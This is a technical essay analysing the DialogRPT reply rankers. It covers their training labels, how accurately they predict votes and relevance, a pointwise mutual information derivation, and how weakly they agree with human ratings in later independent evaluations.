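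The rule from probability theory justifies the product only if the scores are probabilities, which is doubtful because training on pairs leaves their level open. A shift in level doesn't change how a single ranker orders replies to the same context, but it can change their order under the product. For example, if the two replies with the earlier feedback scores of 0.77 and 0.60 have human-likeness scores of 0.5 and 0.6, the products are 0.38 and 0.36, and the first reply ranks higher. Adding 5 to both feedback values of h changes the products to 0.50 and 0.60, and the second reply ranks higher. Fitted weights can correct for a ranker that scores too high everywhere, but not for one whose level varies between contexts. The formula is therefore best seen as a sensible heuristic, to be judged by how well it works in tests.

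### How well do the rankers predict votes and replies?

Differences in score level between contexts don't affect accuracy on held-out pairs, because both replies in a pair answer the same context. Gao and colleagues tested each feedback ranker on 5,000 pairs from 2013 and compared it with four simpler methods.

Two of the baselines use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Forward perplexity measures how badly DialoGPT predicts the reply from the context. Reverse perplexity measures how badly a companion model predicts the context from the reply, which penalizes replies that could follow almost anything. The length baseline scores a reply by the average feedback rank of training replies of the same length. The word baseline gives each word the average rank of the training replies that contain it, then averages over the words in the reply. Neither the length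 baseline nor the word baseline uses the context.

Each cell gives pairwise accuracy, then Spearman correlation:

| Method | Width | Depth | Updown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward perplexity | 0.513 / −0.009 | 0.508 / −0.004 | 0.488 / 0.003 |
| Reverse perplexity | 0.571 / 0.099 | 0.557 / 0.063 | 0.560 / 0.076 |
| Length | 0.595 / 0.229 | 0.543 / 0.134 | 0.531 / 0.063 |
| Words | 0.596 / 0.234 | 0.584 / 0.187 | 0.571 / 0.134 |
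| DialogRPT | 0.752 / 0.357 | 0.695 / 0.317 | 0.683 / 0.295 |

Forward perplexity is no better than guessing. Replies that a chatbot assigns high probability are no more popular than those it assigns low probability, which is a good argument against choosing replies by probability alone. DialogRPT is well ahead of every other method, but it still gets between a quarter and a third of the pairs wrong, even though each pair has a clear winner.

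The word baseline scores low, but it achieves about two fifths of DialogRPT's improvement over guessing without reading the context. Replies with "anyone", "who" or a web link tend to draw more direct answers, while those with "lol", "awesome" or "thanks" tend to draw fewer. DialogRPT has learned similar patterns. Among five sample replies to "I love NLP!", it gives the highest Width score, 0.687, to "Can anyone recommend a nice review paper?" Removing the link from the textbook offer lowers the score only slightly, so DialogRPT relies on more than single tokens. But some of its accuracy surely comes from having learned which kinds of comment do well on Reddit, whatever the conversation is about.

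The Spearman correlations measure how well DialogRPT orders the full set of replies instead of single pairs, and they are only 0.30 to 0.36. As a rough guide, if there were no ties and both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.36 would mean ordering about 62% of all pairs correctly. That is well below the 75% on the Width test pairs, probably because a full ranking includes many replies with nearly equal feedback. A developer choosing among ten similar drafts has a task closer to the full ranking than to the pair test.

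Gao and colleagues also tested each ranker on the kinds of feedback it had not learned from. (The accuracies for Width and Depth on their own tests are slightly higher here than in the main results, and the paper does not explain why.)

| Model | Width pairs | Depth pairs | Updown pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| width | 0.764 | 0.693 | 0.601 |
| depth | 0.749 | 0.701 | 0.588 |
| updown | 0.659 | 0.602 | 0.683 |
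| human_vs_rand | 0.558 | 0.552 | 0.522 |
| Human-likeness score × matching feedback score | 0.746 | 0.675 | 0.666 |

The Width and Depth models are almost interchangeable, as expected, since the width and depth counts correlate at 0.86. Neither predicts votes well. Multiplying by the human-likeness score lowers accuracy on human replies by about two points, which is a small loss if it filters out bad machine-written ones.

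The relevance ranker is barely better than guessing at predicting votes (0.522), so its score is almost no help in choosing which of two fitting replies people like more.

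## What does the relevance score measure?

The relevance ranker's training labels don't depend on votes, so its failure to predict votes is expected. In each training pair, the winner is a reply that someone gave to the context, and the loser is a random human reply from elsewhere on Reddit.

The documentation makes this easy to miss. Microsoft Research's model card correctly states that the score predicts whether a reply belongs to the context "rather than a random response". But the next section, headed with a question about how likely a reply is to get upvotes or answers, mentions more than 100 million examples of human feedback. That section describes the whole DialogRPT family, and it is probably why Su and colleagues described their coherence metric in the same terms.

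Votes could still affect the relevance score indirectly. Microsoft Research reuses the Updown data and replaces only the losing comments with random replies, so the winners are comments that beat a rival on votes. If the random replies are less popular on average, the network could reduce its loss a little by learning what popular comments look like. The effect must be small, since the ranker barely beats guessing on vote pairs.

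### Testing the rankers on each other's tasks

Gao and colleagues also tested whether each ranker could do the jobs of the others. These are the pairwise accuracies that matter most for a coherence metric:

| Ranker | Pair of replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| width, depth and updown | Real reply against random reply | 0.51–0.53 |
| human_vs_rand | Real reply against random reply | 0.84 |
| human_vs_rand | Human reply against DialoGPT reply | 0.41 |
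| human_vs_machine | Human reply against DialoGPT reply | about 0.98 |

The feedback rankers are very poor measures of coherence. They do little better than chance at telling a real reply from a comment taken from an unrelated thread. Both replies in each training pair answered the same context, so checking whether a reply fitted that context did not help to predict which one won. A researcher who loads the updown model by mistake will get scores that look plausible but contain almost no information about coherence.

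The relevance ranker's 84% accuracy shows that it compares the reply with the context, since people wrote both replies and they differ in little besides how well they fit. It still gets about one pair in six wrong, even though random replies are the easiest wrong replies to spot. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a random reply sometimes fits the context by chance.

The 41% is more of a problem for anyone who wants to grade chatbots, because it means that the relevance ranker scored DialoGPT's reply above the human one 59% of the time. The ranker may not have been wrong, since Reddit users joke, change the subject and answer obliquely, while DialoGPT chose each word here from the most probable candidates, which tends to keep a reply on topic. But the replies are labelled only by who wrote them, so the test can't show whether DialoGPT's replies fitted better. Either way, a chatbot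 can score above the average for human replies, and doing so doesn't show that it is more coherent than people.

### What the loss converges to

Because the negatives are random, we can also work out what the ranker would learn with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. Suppose a context c comes with two replies, r₁ and r₂, in random order. One is the real reply, and the other is drawn at random from the replies to all contexts. Let p(r|c) be the probability that a person answers c with r, and p(r) the probability that the random draw gives r.

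If r₁ is the real reply, the probability of seeing this pair is p(r₁|c) × p(r₂). If r₂ is the real one, it is p(r₂|c) × p(r₁). Both cases are equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

P(r₁ is real) = p(r₁|c) p(r₂) / [p(r₁|c) p(r₂) + p(r₂|c) p(r₁)]

Now divide the top and bottom by p(r₁) p(r₂), and write ρ(r) for p(r|c) / p(r):

P(r₁ is real) = ρ(r₁) / [ρ(r₁) + ρ(r₂)]

The density ratio ρ is how many times more likely a reply is in this context than across all contexts. The result has the form of the Bradley-Terry model, with ρ as each reply's strength.

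The ranker's own estimate of the same probability is e^(h₁) / (e^(h₁) + e^(h₂)). Suppose the true probability is q and the ranker's estimate is x. The average loss is then

−q log x − (1 − q) log(1 − x)

Its slope is −q/x + (1 − q)/(1 − x), which is zero when x = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the ranker's estimate equals the true probability for every pair, which requires

e^(h₁) / e^(h₂) = ρ(r₁) / ρ(r₂)

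Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

h₁ − log ρ(r₁) = h₂ − log ρ(r₂)

This holds for any two replies to c, so h − log ρ must be the same number for all of them. Call it k(c). The ideal score is

h(r, c) = log [p(r|c) / p(r)] + k(c)

The logarithm of the density ratio is called the pointwise mutual information (PMI). The constant k(c) is the level that training on pairs does not determine.

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, gave this derivation for one real example among any number of random ones, and named the loss InfoNCE. DialogRPT's loss is the case with a single random example. The number of negatives does not change the ideal score, so DialogRPT loses nothing in principle by using only one. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved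 that the loss determines the ratio only up to an arbitrary factor for each context. Taking the logarithm turns that factor into k(c).

An alternative is to train the network to classify each reply separately as real or not. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) compares this approach with ranking and proves that the yes-or-no loss is guaranteed to recover the right probabilities only if the network can also get the level right for every context. The ranking loss doesn't require this because the level cancels. Leaving the level open therefore means that training can focus on the order of the replies.

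A ranker only approximates the ideal score. Most replies longer than a few words occur once or never in the data, so the network has to estimate their probabilities from similar replies. Nobody can check the score directly, because nobody knows how often people would answer "I love NLP!" by offering a textbook.

The p(r) in the formula also depends on where the negatives came from. DialogRPT's came from Reddit, so a reply counts as common if it is common on Reddit. A phrase that customer-service agents use constantly but Reddit users rarely write would count as rare, and could score too high in a test on customer-service chats.

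### A worked example

Here are three invented replies to one context:

| Reply | Probability in this context | Probability across all contexts | Density ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| Generic | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Off-topic | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | −4.6 |

The generic reply is ten times as probable in this context as the specific one, so a chatbot that picks the most probable reply would choose it. But the generic reply is just as probable in other contexts, while the specific reply is a thousand times more probable here than elsewhere. An ideal relevance ranker would therefore put the specific reply first. It would put the off-topic reply last because that reply is a hundred times less probable here than elsewhere.

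The ratios also give the probability that each reply would win a pair:

- The specific reply beats the generic one with probability 1,000 / 1,001 = 0.999.
- The generic reply beats the off-topic one with probability 1 / 1.01 = 0.990.
- The specific reply beats the off-topic one with probability 1,000 / 1,000.01 = 0.99999.

The same arithmetic works on the scores in Microsoft Research's model card, because all three replies there answer "I love NLP!" and the shared level cancels. A score s corresponds to odds of s / (1 − s), which are 3.07 for "Can you tell me how it works?", 1.71 for "Me too!" and 0.028 for the line about a basketball player. By the ranker's estimate, the density ratio of the question is 1.8 times that of "Me too!", and the ratio of "Me too!" is about 62 times that of the basketball line. The question would beat "Me too!" with a probability of 0.64.

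So the ranker sharply separates the off-topic line from the other two, but hardly separates the specific question from the short agreement. This is partly because people say "Me too!" far more often after a statement of taste than after, for example, a request for directions. Its true ratio here is therefore probably well above 1.

The density ratio measures coherence in the sense that a reply is typical of its context and not of others. It does not measure whether the reply is true, kind or useful. If people often wrongly answer "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Sydney", that answer is much more likely after the question than elsewhere, and an ideal relevance ranker would give it a high score. An insult that people typically use in reply to a certain kind of remark would also score well.

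### Finding the real reply in a list

Gao and colleagues also measured how well the relevance ranker finds real replies in longer lists. It had learned only from Reddit, so the other three corpora show how well its skill transfers. DailyDialog is a collection of everyday conversations. The figures are Hits@k, as listed in the repository, on 5,000 test samples:

| Corpus | Guessing | BM25 | Forward perplexity | Reverse perplexity | ConveRT | Relevance ranker |
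|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.560 | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.886 |
| DailyDialog | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.176 | 0.457 | 0.380 | 0.621 |
| Twitter | 0.05 | 0.178 | 0.107 | 0.440 | 0.439 | 0.548 |
| PersonaChat | 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.108 | 0.449 | 0.197 | 0.479 |

BM25 is a search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, and ConveRT is an earlier neural network for selecting replies. The lists outside Reddit had one real reply among 20 candidates, so 0.621 means that the ranker put the real DailyDialog reply first 62% of the time. This is a strong result for a corpus that the model had never seen. (BM25's score on Reddit is below guessing. One possible cause is that many real replies share no words with their context and tie with the distractors at zero.)

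Reverse perplexity is the best baseline on every corpus, and the density ratio explains why. By Bayes' rule,

p(r|c) / p(r) = p(c|r) / p(c)

Every reply in the list has the same context, so p(c) is constant. Ranking the replies by their density ratio therefore gives the same order as ranking them by p(c|r), the probability of the context given the reply, which is what reverse perplexity measures. The relevance ranker and the reverse model both estimate this order, and the ranker does better because it was trained directly on the task.

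Its lead is smallest on PersonaChat, at 0.479 against 0.449. A ranker that sees only the conversation lacks the assigned persona that would explain a speaker's sudden remark about owning two dogs. Reddit comments also contain few examples of this kind of chat.

### Why random replies are easy to reject

*Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2020) describes two faults in tests with random distractors. First, the distractors are often so unrelated to the context that a system can reject them by their words alone. For example, it can reject "I play tennis." as a response to "Do you have a car?" without understanding either sentence. Second, some distractors are acceptable responses. "I don't know." often turns up as a distractor because it is common in conversation, but it would be an acceptable answer to many questions.

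To avoid both faults, the researchers built a test of 1,019 multiple-choice questions from DailyDialog, each with the real reply and three wrong ones. They searched film and television subtitles for lines that shared content words with the real reply, then asked five crowdworkers to rate each line and removed any line that most of the raters found acceptable. In one question, someone has just learned which button to press on a camera. The real reply is "Do I have to focus it?", and all three distractors also contain the word "focus", including "But I do have ninja focus."

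A simple method that only compares content words answered 67.1% of the questions correctly when the distractors were random, but 46.1% with the chosen ones. Guessing would give 25%, so about half of the method's advantage over guessing with random distractors came from distractors that were easy to reject by their words.

Random distractors can also make a test unreliable. Sato and colleagues ranked ten chatbots by how often each gave the real reply the highest probability, then compared this ranking with one based on human ratings of the chatbots' own replies. They repeated this with 100 random sets of distractors, and the correlation ranged from 0.06 to 0.67. The chosen distractors gave a correlation of 0.48, which was barely above the random average of 0.43 and not statistically significant with ten systems. The study is therefore better evidence against random distractors than for chosen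 ones. Gao and colleagues used about five times as many test samples, which should make their figures more stable.

People don't always find the real reply either, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. In *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016) gave people the same kind of task on three datasets. The participants did much better than chance, but their accuracy varied with the subject matter and their expertise. The best models of the time matched novices but not experts.

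The same problem affects training. In theory the ideal score also orders two plausible replies correctly, because the derivation holds for any pair. But a random negative is seldom plausible, so the ranker rarely trains on such pairs. Matching topics is enough to give a low loss on most pairs, so a ranker that can do this learns very little more from them. In the worked example, the specific reply beats the off-topic one with probability 0.99999, so the gradient on the scores is only 0.00001.

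Picking the best of a chatbot's drafts is a very different task, because the drafts are usually all on topic. Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022) tested DialogRPT on this task in *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*. They took conversations between real users and an Amazon Alexa chatbot, and used templates and several neural generators to produce about five candidate replies per turn. Annotators marked a candidate as appropriate if it was relevant and did not contradict what the chatbot had said earlier. A turn could have more than one appropriate candidate, and the researchers dropped turns that had none.

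The relevance ranker did best of the five DialogRPT models, but the reply it ranked first was appropriate only 48.1% of the time. The dataset's totals imply that a turn in the test had about 2.1 appropriate replies among 5.4 candidates, so a random pick would have been right roughly 39% of the time. The ranker was therefore only about nine points better than guessing, even though it puts the real reply first among 20 candidates in 62% of DailyDialog lists.

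Some of the gap is probably due to the change of setting, since spoken exchanges with Alexa are very different from Reddit threads. Hedayatnia and colleagues also trained the same ranker on labeled replies from their own chatbot, which raised the figure to 64.7%. The network could therefore make better choices, but this training changed both the setting and the kind of negatives, so we can't attribute the gain to harder negatives alone.

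### Estimating the ratio itself

If the density ratio is the real target, a score without the unknown k(c) would be useful. A score of 0 would then always mean that a reply is as likely in its conversation as elsewhere, and scores from different conversations would be comparable.

Ryu and colleagues fix the level by adding an "anchor" to InfoNCE. In some training examples every candidate is random, and the model has to recognize that none is real. With an anchor of weight ν, the model's probability that none is real is

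ν / (ν + sum of the estimated ratios)

Multiplying all the ratios by a constant now changes this probability, so their overall level is no longer arbitrary. The anchor made estimates of mutual information, the average PMI, much more accurate. It didn't improve the features the network learned for other tasks, which suggests that the level matters mainly for interpreting the number itself.

Guo, Huang and Kong (2026), in *PMIScore*, applied a different loss to dialogue. They present PMI as a measure of engagement, by which they mean how closely a reply responds to what came before, not how many votes or answers it would attract. Their method has four steps:

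1. Take real pairs of context and reply from a corpus, and make negative pairs by combining contexts with replies from elsewhere.
2. Put each pair into a prompt about relevance, and run it through a language model whose parameters stay fixed. The output is a list of numbers that represents the pair.
3. Feed that list to a small neural network that computes one score, s, limited to the range from −20 to 20.
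4. Train only the small network, with the loss L = −(average of s over real pairs) + (average of e^s over negative pairs).

To see why this gives the PMI, consider one particular pair of context and reply. It turns up among the real pairs with probability p(c, r) and among randomly combined pairs with probability p(c) p(r). Its contribution to the loss is

−p(c, r) s + p(c) p(r) e^s

The loss is lowest when e^s equals the density ratio p(c, r) / [p(c) p(r)], so the ideal s is the PMI, with no constant added. The average of e^s over negative pairs is then 1. Adding 5 to every score would lower the first term of the loss by 5 but raise the second from 1 to about 148, so the loss fixes the overall level of the scores.

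Guo and colleagues expect PMI to be near zero for generic replies and low for replies that copy the context. The formula supports the first claim if the generic reply is equally likely after every context, but it doesn't support the second. Suppose one person in 10,000 answers "I love NLP!" by repeating it, and the sentence makes up one in 100 million replies overall. The ratio of these probabilities is 10,000 and its logarithm is 9.2, which is higher than the PMI of the specific reply in the worked example. PMI would be low for this copied reply only if people copied far more rarely than that.

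#### A test with known answers

True PMI values are unknown for real conversations, so Guo and colleagues created artificial conversations. They wrote 20 contexts and 20 replies and chose the probability of each of the 400 combinations, which fixes the PMI of every pair. They then sampled 5,000 pairs and had a language model paraphrase them for variety. In the "diagonal" set, each context was mostly paired with one reply. In the "block" set, contexts and replies were paired by topic, and in the "independent" set they were unrelated.

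The researchers compared PMIScore with InfoNCE and other methods, using six language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to represent the text. These are the ranges over the six models:

| Artificial data | PMIScore, correlation with true PMI | InfoNCE, correlation with true PMI | PMIScore, mean squared error | InfoNCE, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.47–0.81 | 0.37–0.75 | 0.34–1.29 | 0.70–12.09 |
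| Diagonal | 0.53–0.66 | 0.39–0.60 | 1.73–3.21 | 2.40–9.88 |

On the independent set, where the true PMI is zero, PMIScore's error was about 0.25 and InfoNCE's was between 3.2 and 23. This comparison is a little unfair, because InfoNCE is not designed to get the level of the PMI right, and a wrong level inflates the squared error. Correlation is more informative, and PMIScore's was higher than InfoNCE's with every language model on both the block and the diagonal data. Even so, recovering the PMI was hard. The best correlation was only 0.81, although the paraphrases were based on just 20 contexts and 20 replies.

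#### A test on rated conversations

For real conversations, Guo and colleagues used data from a DSTC-11 competition track on dialogue metrics. They trained on 3,000 pairs of context and reply in English and 3,000 in Chinese, then compared the scores with human ratings of relevance for 375 English and 1,589 Chinese pairs.

The table gives averages over the six language models. AUC is the probability that a real reply scores higher than a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The correlations are Spearman correlations.

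| Method | English, AUC | English, correlation with raters | Chinese, AUC | Chinese, correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMIScore | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| MINE | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| InfoNCE | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| KDE | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

KDE estimates the probabilities directly from how densely the examples cluster. MINE is an older method whose loss replaces the average of e^s with the logarithm of that average. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change this loss, but adding 5 only for contexts about cooking does. MINE therefore determines the scores up to a single constant for the whole dataset, while InfoNCE determines them up to a separate constant for each context.

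This difference helps explain the results. The rated pairs come from many different conversations, so the level of one context's scores relative to another's can affect agreement with raters. MINE and PMIScore both fix those relative levels, and they agree with the raters almost equally well. InfoNCE does not, and it falls behind by much more on the ratings than on AUC. Guo and colleagues attribute PMIScore's better agreement to its fixed scale, but the overall level can't be the reason, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a rank correlation. DialogRPT's relevance ranker, like InfoNCE, doesn't fix the relative levels of different contexts, so its agreement with raters probably also falls when a researcher pools replies from many contexts.

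PMIScore has the highest average in both languages, but KDE agreed better with the English raters for two of the six language models (0.482 to 0.407 with Phi-4-mini and 0.393 to 0.384 with Llama-3.2-3B). The paper also describes two ways of choosing the negatives. The main text describes three per real pair, each with a 10% chance of coming from the same conversation, while the appendix describes four, one of which always comes from it. Either way, the negatives are not purely random, so the score on real conversations is not exactly the PMI. A reply that would suit any point in the same conversation gets a lower score than the PMI formula would give it.

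Better performance at rejecting negatives also did not always mean better agreement with people. With Qwen3-8B, the largest of the six models, PMIScore had a higher AUC in English than in Chinese (0.952 vs. 0.884) but a lower correlation with the raters (0.467 vs. 0.579).

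## How closely do the scores agree with human raters?

Gao and colleagues tested DialogRPT against human judgments on 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies to the same context, apparently all from DialoGPT. Five judges per pair chose the reply they would rather send or receive. They saw the replies side by side without vote counts, so herding and placement could not affect their choices.

| Score used to pick the better reply | Accuracy | Pearson correlation |
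|---|---|---|
| Forward perplexity | 0.539 (±0.033) | 0.082 (±0.060) |
| Reverse perplexity | 0.548 (±0.031) | 0.094 (±0.056) |
| Weighted feedback scores only | 0.629 (±0.014) | 0.201 (±0.019) |
| Human-likeness × Width | 0.749 (±0.008) | 0.465 (±0.012) |
| Human-likeness × Depth | 0.762 (±0.009) | 0.467 (±0.013) |
| Human-likeness × Updown | 0.760 (±0.008) | 0.470 (±0.013) |
| Human-likeness × weighted feedback scores | 0.792 (±0.010) | 0.518 (±0.015) |

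The numbers in brackets are standard errors from ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the pairs into ten parts, fits the weights on nine and tests them on the tenth, then repeats until every part has been the test once. The ensemble's 0.792 therefore comes from testing weights on pairs that weren't used to fit them. But all ten parts had the same kind of replies and judges, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the weights would work elsewhere. Gao and colleagues note that the best weights may depend on the test set and on the instructions to the judges.

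Perplexity did about as badly as it had on votes, with an accuracy of 0.539, little more than one standard error above guessing. The full ensemble did far better, and most of its success seems to come from the human-likeness score. Accuracy drops to 0.629 without that score, whereas any of the three feedback rankers combined with it gets about three pairs in four right.

The results don't include the human-likeness score alone, so they don't show how much training on votes and replies added. That training added five points if the human-likeness score would have reached 0.74 alone, but fourteen if it would have reached 0.65. The human-likeness score also had an advantage in this test because its training included millions of pairs in which the worse reply came from DialoGPT. It may have learned to detect that particular chatbot's faults.

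The fitted weights were 1.0 for Updown, 0.48 for Depth and −0.50 for Width. Gao and colleagues' sample scores for five replies to "I love NLP!" show the effect:

| Reply | Updown | Depth | Width | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of a free textbook | 0.612 | 0.409 | 0.319 | 0.65 |
| "Can you tell me how it works?" | 0.348 | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.36 |
| "It's super useful and more and more powerful!" | 0.296 | 0.164 | 0.054 | 0.35 |
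| "Can anyone recommend a nice review paper?" | 0.332 | 0.562 | 0.687 | 0.26 |
| "Me too!" | 0.171 | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.18 |

The request for a review paper scores higher than the "super useful" remark on both Updown and Depth, but it ranks lower overall because its Width score is high and Width has a negative weight. Gao and colleagues conclude that people favor replies that prolong a conversation and don't address too broad an audience. The negative weight is weak evidence that people dislike replies that many others would answer, because Width and Depth scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes their weights hard to estimate separately, and Gao and colleagues give no margin of error for them. The conclusion is still plausible, since "Can anyone recommend" suits a forum better than a chat between two people.

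### An independent comparison

The results were much worse when Yeh and colleagues compared 23 metrics on ten sets of human ratings in 2021. The table gives turn-level Spearman correlations except where it says "whole conversations". An asterisk marks a DialogRPT correlation that is not statistically significant.

| Ratings | Average context, in words | Source of the replies | DialogRPT | Best metric |
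|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredictiveEngage-DailyDialog | 12 | Simple chatbot and people | 0.533 | 0.699 (USL-H) |
| HolisticEval-DailyDialog, coherence | 14 | Simple chatbots | 0.332 | 0.764 (HolisticEval) |
| GRADE-ConvAI2 | 23 | Stronger chatbots | 0.158 | 0.571 (GRADE) |
| GRADE-DailyDialog | 25 | Stronger chatbots | 0.037* | 0.363 (DEB) |
| GRADE-EmpatheticDialogue | 28 | Stronger chatbots | 0.203 | 0.395 (DEB) |
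| DSTC6 (Twitter) | 31 | Simple chatbots | 0.155 | 0.337 (BERTScore) |
| FED, single replies | 87 | Leading chatbots of 2020 | −0.086* | 0.323 (DynaEval) |
| FED, whole conversations | 87 | Leading chatbots of 2020 | −0.214 | 0.547 (DynaEval) |
| USR-PersonaChat | 98 | Simple chatbots | −0.083* | 0.523 (USL-H) |
| DSTC9, whole conversations | 232 | Leading chatbots of 2020 | 0.069 | 0.140 (FlowScore) |
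| USR-TopicalChat | 236 | Simple chatbots | 0.105* | 0.423 (USR) |

DialogRPT was not the best metric on any of these sets. It scored 0.533 on PredictiveEngage-DailyDialog, fifth among the 11 metrics with a result there, but on most of the other sets its scores had little relation to the ratings. Even METEOR, an old metric that counts words shared with a reference response, agreed with raters better than DialogRPT on four of the six sets that had references.

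The last column exaggerates the gap a little, because HolisticEval, GRADE and USR each came first on ratings that their own makers had collected, and Yeh and colleagues found that most metrics do best on the data their makers first tested them on. But DialogRPT is also far behind metrics without this advantage. GRADE reached 0.697 on the HolisticEval ratings, and a metric called DEB reached 0.504 on GRADE-ConvAI2.

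The negative correlation on FED's whole conversations means that DialogRPT tended to give higher scores to conversations that people liked less. DialogRPT was not trained to score whole conversations, because its training pairs compare single replies.

#### Ranking whole chatbots

DialogRPT did better at ranking whole chatbots in the DSTC9 competition. *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (Mehri, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organizers recruited users through Facebook advertisements to chat with the entries, then paid crowdworkers to rate 200 conversations per chatbot. DialogRPT's system-level correlation with these ratings was 0.685 (Pearson) and 0.555 (Spearman), compared with 0.907 and 0.900 for FlowScore, the best metric.

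DialogRPT's Spearman correlation of 0.555 is not statistically significant. Yeh and colleagues report 20 chatbots, but there were almost certainly 11. The competition's interactive task had 11 systems, 200 conversations from each make up the 2,200 in the dataset, and a correlation of 0.555 would have been significant with 20 chatbots. A much simpler measure, the average number of turns users chose to spend with a chatbot, did better than DialogRPT. Its Spearman correlation with the chatbot's rating was 0.94.

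#### Longer contexts

Yeh and colleagues also grouped the rated replies by the length of their context. Most metrics agreed less with raters as contexts got longer, but DialogRPT agreed more. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2, the model that DialogRPT and two other metrics that improved are based on. Most of the others use BERT, an earlier language model.

This explanation is doubtful for DialogRPT, because Microsoft Research trained it on at most 50 tokens of context and reply combined. The table also shows roughly the opposite pattern. Agreement is best on the two sets with the shortest contexts, and there is very little on the four with the longest. The sets differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that long contexts hurt DialogRPT. But those differences could also explain the improvement that Yeh and colleagues saw, if their longer groups came mostly from different sets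 than their shorter ones.

### The relevance ranker on its own

None of these figures is clearly for the relevance ranker alone. Yeh and colleagues don't give the formula for their DialogRPT ensemble, but they say that when they tested a specific quality, they used a metric's score for that quality if it had one. The 0.332 for coherence could therefore be the relevance ranker's, but they don't confirm this.

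The difference matters because relevance has a limited role in the ensemble. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, give the formula from the original code:

score = (Updown + 0.48 × Depth − 0.5 × Width) × (human_vs_rand + human_vs_machine) / 2

Suppose two replies have the same feedback scores and both get 0.5 from human_vs_machine. One is on topic and gets 0.754 from the relevance ranker, while the other is as off-topic as the basketball line on Microsoft Research's model card and gets 0.027. The second factor is then 0.63 for the first reply and 0.26 for the second. The off-topic reply's final score is therefore about 42% of the other's, and it would need a much higher upvote prediction to rank first.

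Vasselli and colleagues also tested the parts separately, comparing each with the human rating closest to it in meaning. They used 100 DailyDialog contexts with nine replies each and 60 Topical-Chat contexts with about six each. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Part of DialogRPT | Human rating | DailyDialog, τ | Topical-Chat, τ |
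|---|---|---|---|
| human_vs_rand | Relevance | 0.162 | 0.075 |
| Weighted feedback scores | Content | −0.008 | 0.156 |
| human_vs_machine | Naturalness or grammar | −0.082 | 0.120 |
| Full ensemble | Overall quality | 0.016 | 0.184 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.162 means the relevance ranker and the raters put 58% of pairs in the same order. The ensemble's figure was 51% on DailyDialog, compared with 79% in Gao and colleagues' test. UniEval, a newer metric with about 800 million parameters, had a τ of 0.381 for relevance on DailyDialog, or 69% of pairs in the same order.

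Vasselli and Watanabe's shorter 2024 paper, *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics*, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.233 for the relevance ranker on DailyDialog, which they call small but significant. Its τ is also 0.162, so the Spearman figure is another measure of the same result, not a second confirmation.

On DailyDialog, the relevance ranker's scores agree with human ratings of relevance more closely than the ensemble's scores agree with ratings of overall quality, but the agreement is still weak. It is even weaker on Topical-Chat. Two sets of ratings are limited evidence for a model that researchers have used as a ready-made coherence metric.

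#### Did people see the drop in coherence?

Su and colleagues found that DialoGPT's average coherence score from the relevance ranker fell from 0.749 without a prompt to 0.390 with prompts from a prompt writer trained on 500 examples per new emotion. The chatbot became much better at expressing the requested emotion, as a classifier's average probability for that emotion rose from 0.089 to 0.747. With a second prompt writer, which had already practiced on other emotions, the final coherence score was 0.441.

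An average of 0.390 is hard to interpret because every reply could be mediocre, or half could score about 0.754, like "Can you tell me how it works?" on the model card, and the rest 0.027, like the basketball line.

Su and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare replies for coherence, defined as whether a reply is related to its context. The workers made 330 judgments for topics and 90 for emotions. They compared the second prompt writer with the unprompted chatbot and with the first prompt writer. They never compared the system that scored 0.390 directly with the unprompted chatbot.

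Su and colleagues conclude from the workers' judgments that their method maintained coherence. But the relevance ranker's scores fell from 0.749 without a prompt to between 0.37 and 0.41 on topics and between 0.44 and 0.66 on emotions with the second prompt writer, depending on how long it had trained. So people apparently did not see a drop as large as the one in the scores. This isn't a proper test of the ranker, because Su and colleagues don't say how much training the rated version had or compare the workers' choices with the ranker's scores reply by reply. With only 90 judgments on emotions, a moderate loss of coherence could also have gone unnoticed.

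### Why did DialogRPT do so much worse in later tests?

Gao and colleagues' judges compared two replies to the same context, while the later studies correlated scores across many contexts. The DailyDialog ratings that Vasselli and colleagues used cover 900 replies, which form 404,550 pairs. Only 3,600 of these, fewer than 1%, are pairs of replies to the same context. If the researchers pooled all the replies, as is usual for turn-level correlations, the result depends almost entirely on comparisons between replies to different contexts, and DialogRPT's training does not determine how such replies should rank.

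None of these studies measured how much pooling lowers DialogRPT's correlations, though the researchers could have done so by computing a correlation within each context and averaging the results. Two results suggest that pooling is not the whole explanation. GRADE also learned from comparisons between better and worse replies, yet its correlations on pooled ratings reached 0.571 and 0.697. In the Alexa study by Hedayatnia and colleagues, the relevance ranker chose among replies to the same context and was only about nine points better than a random pick.

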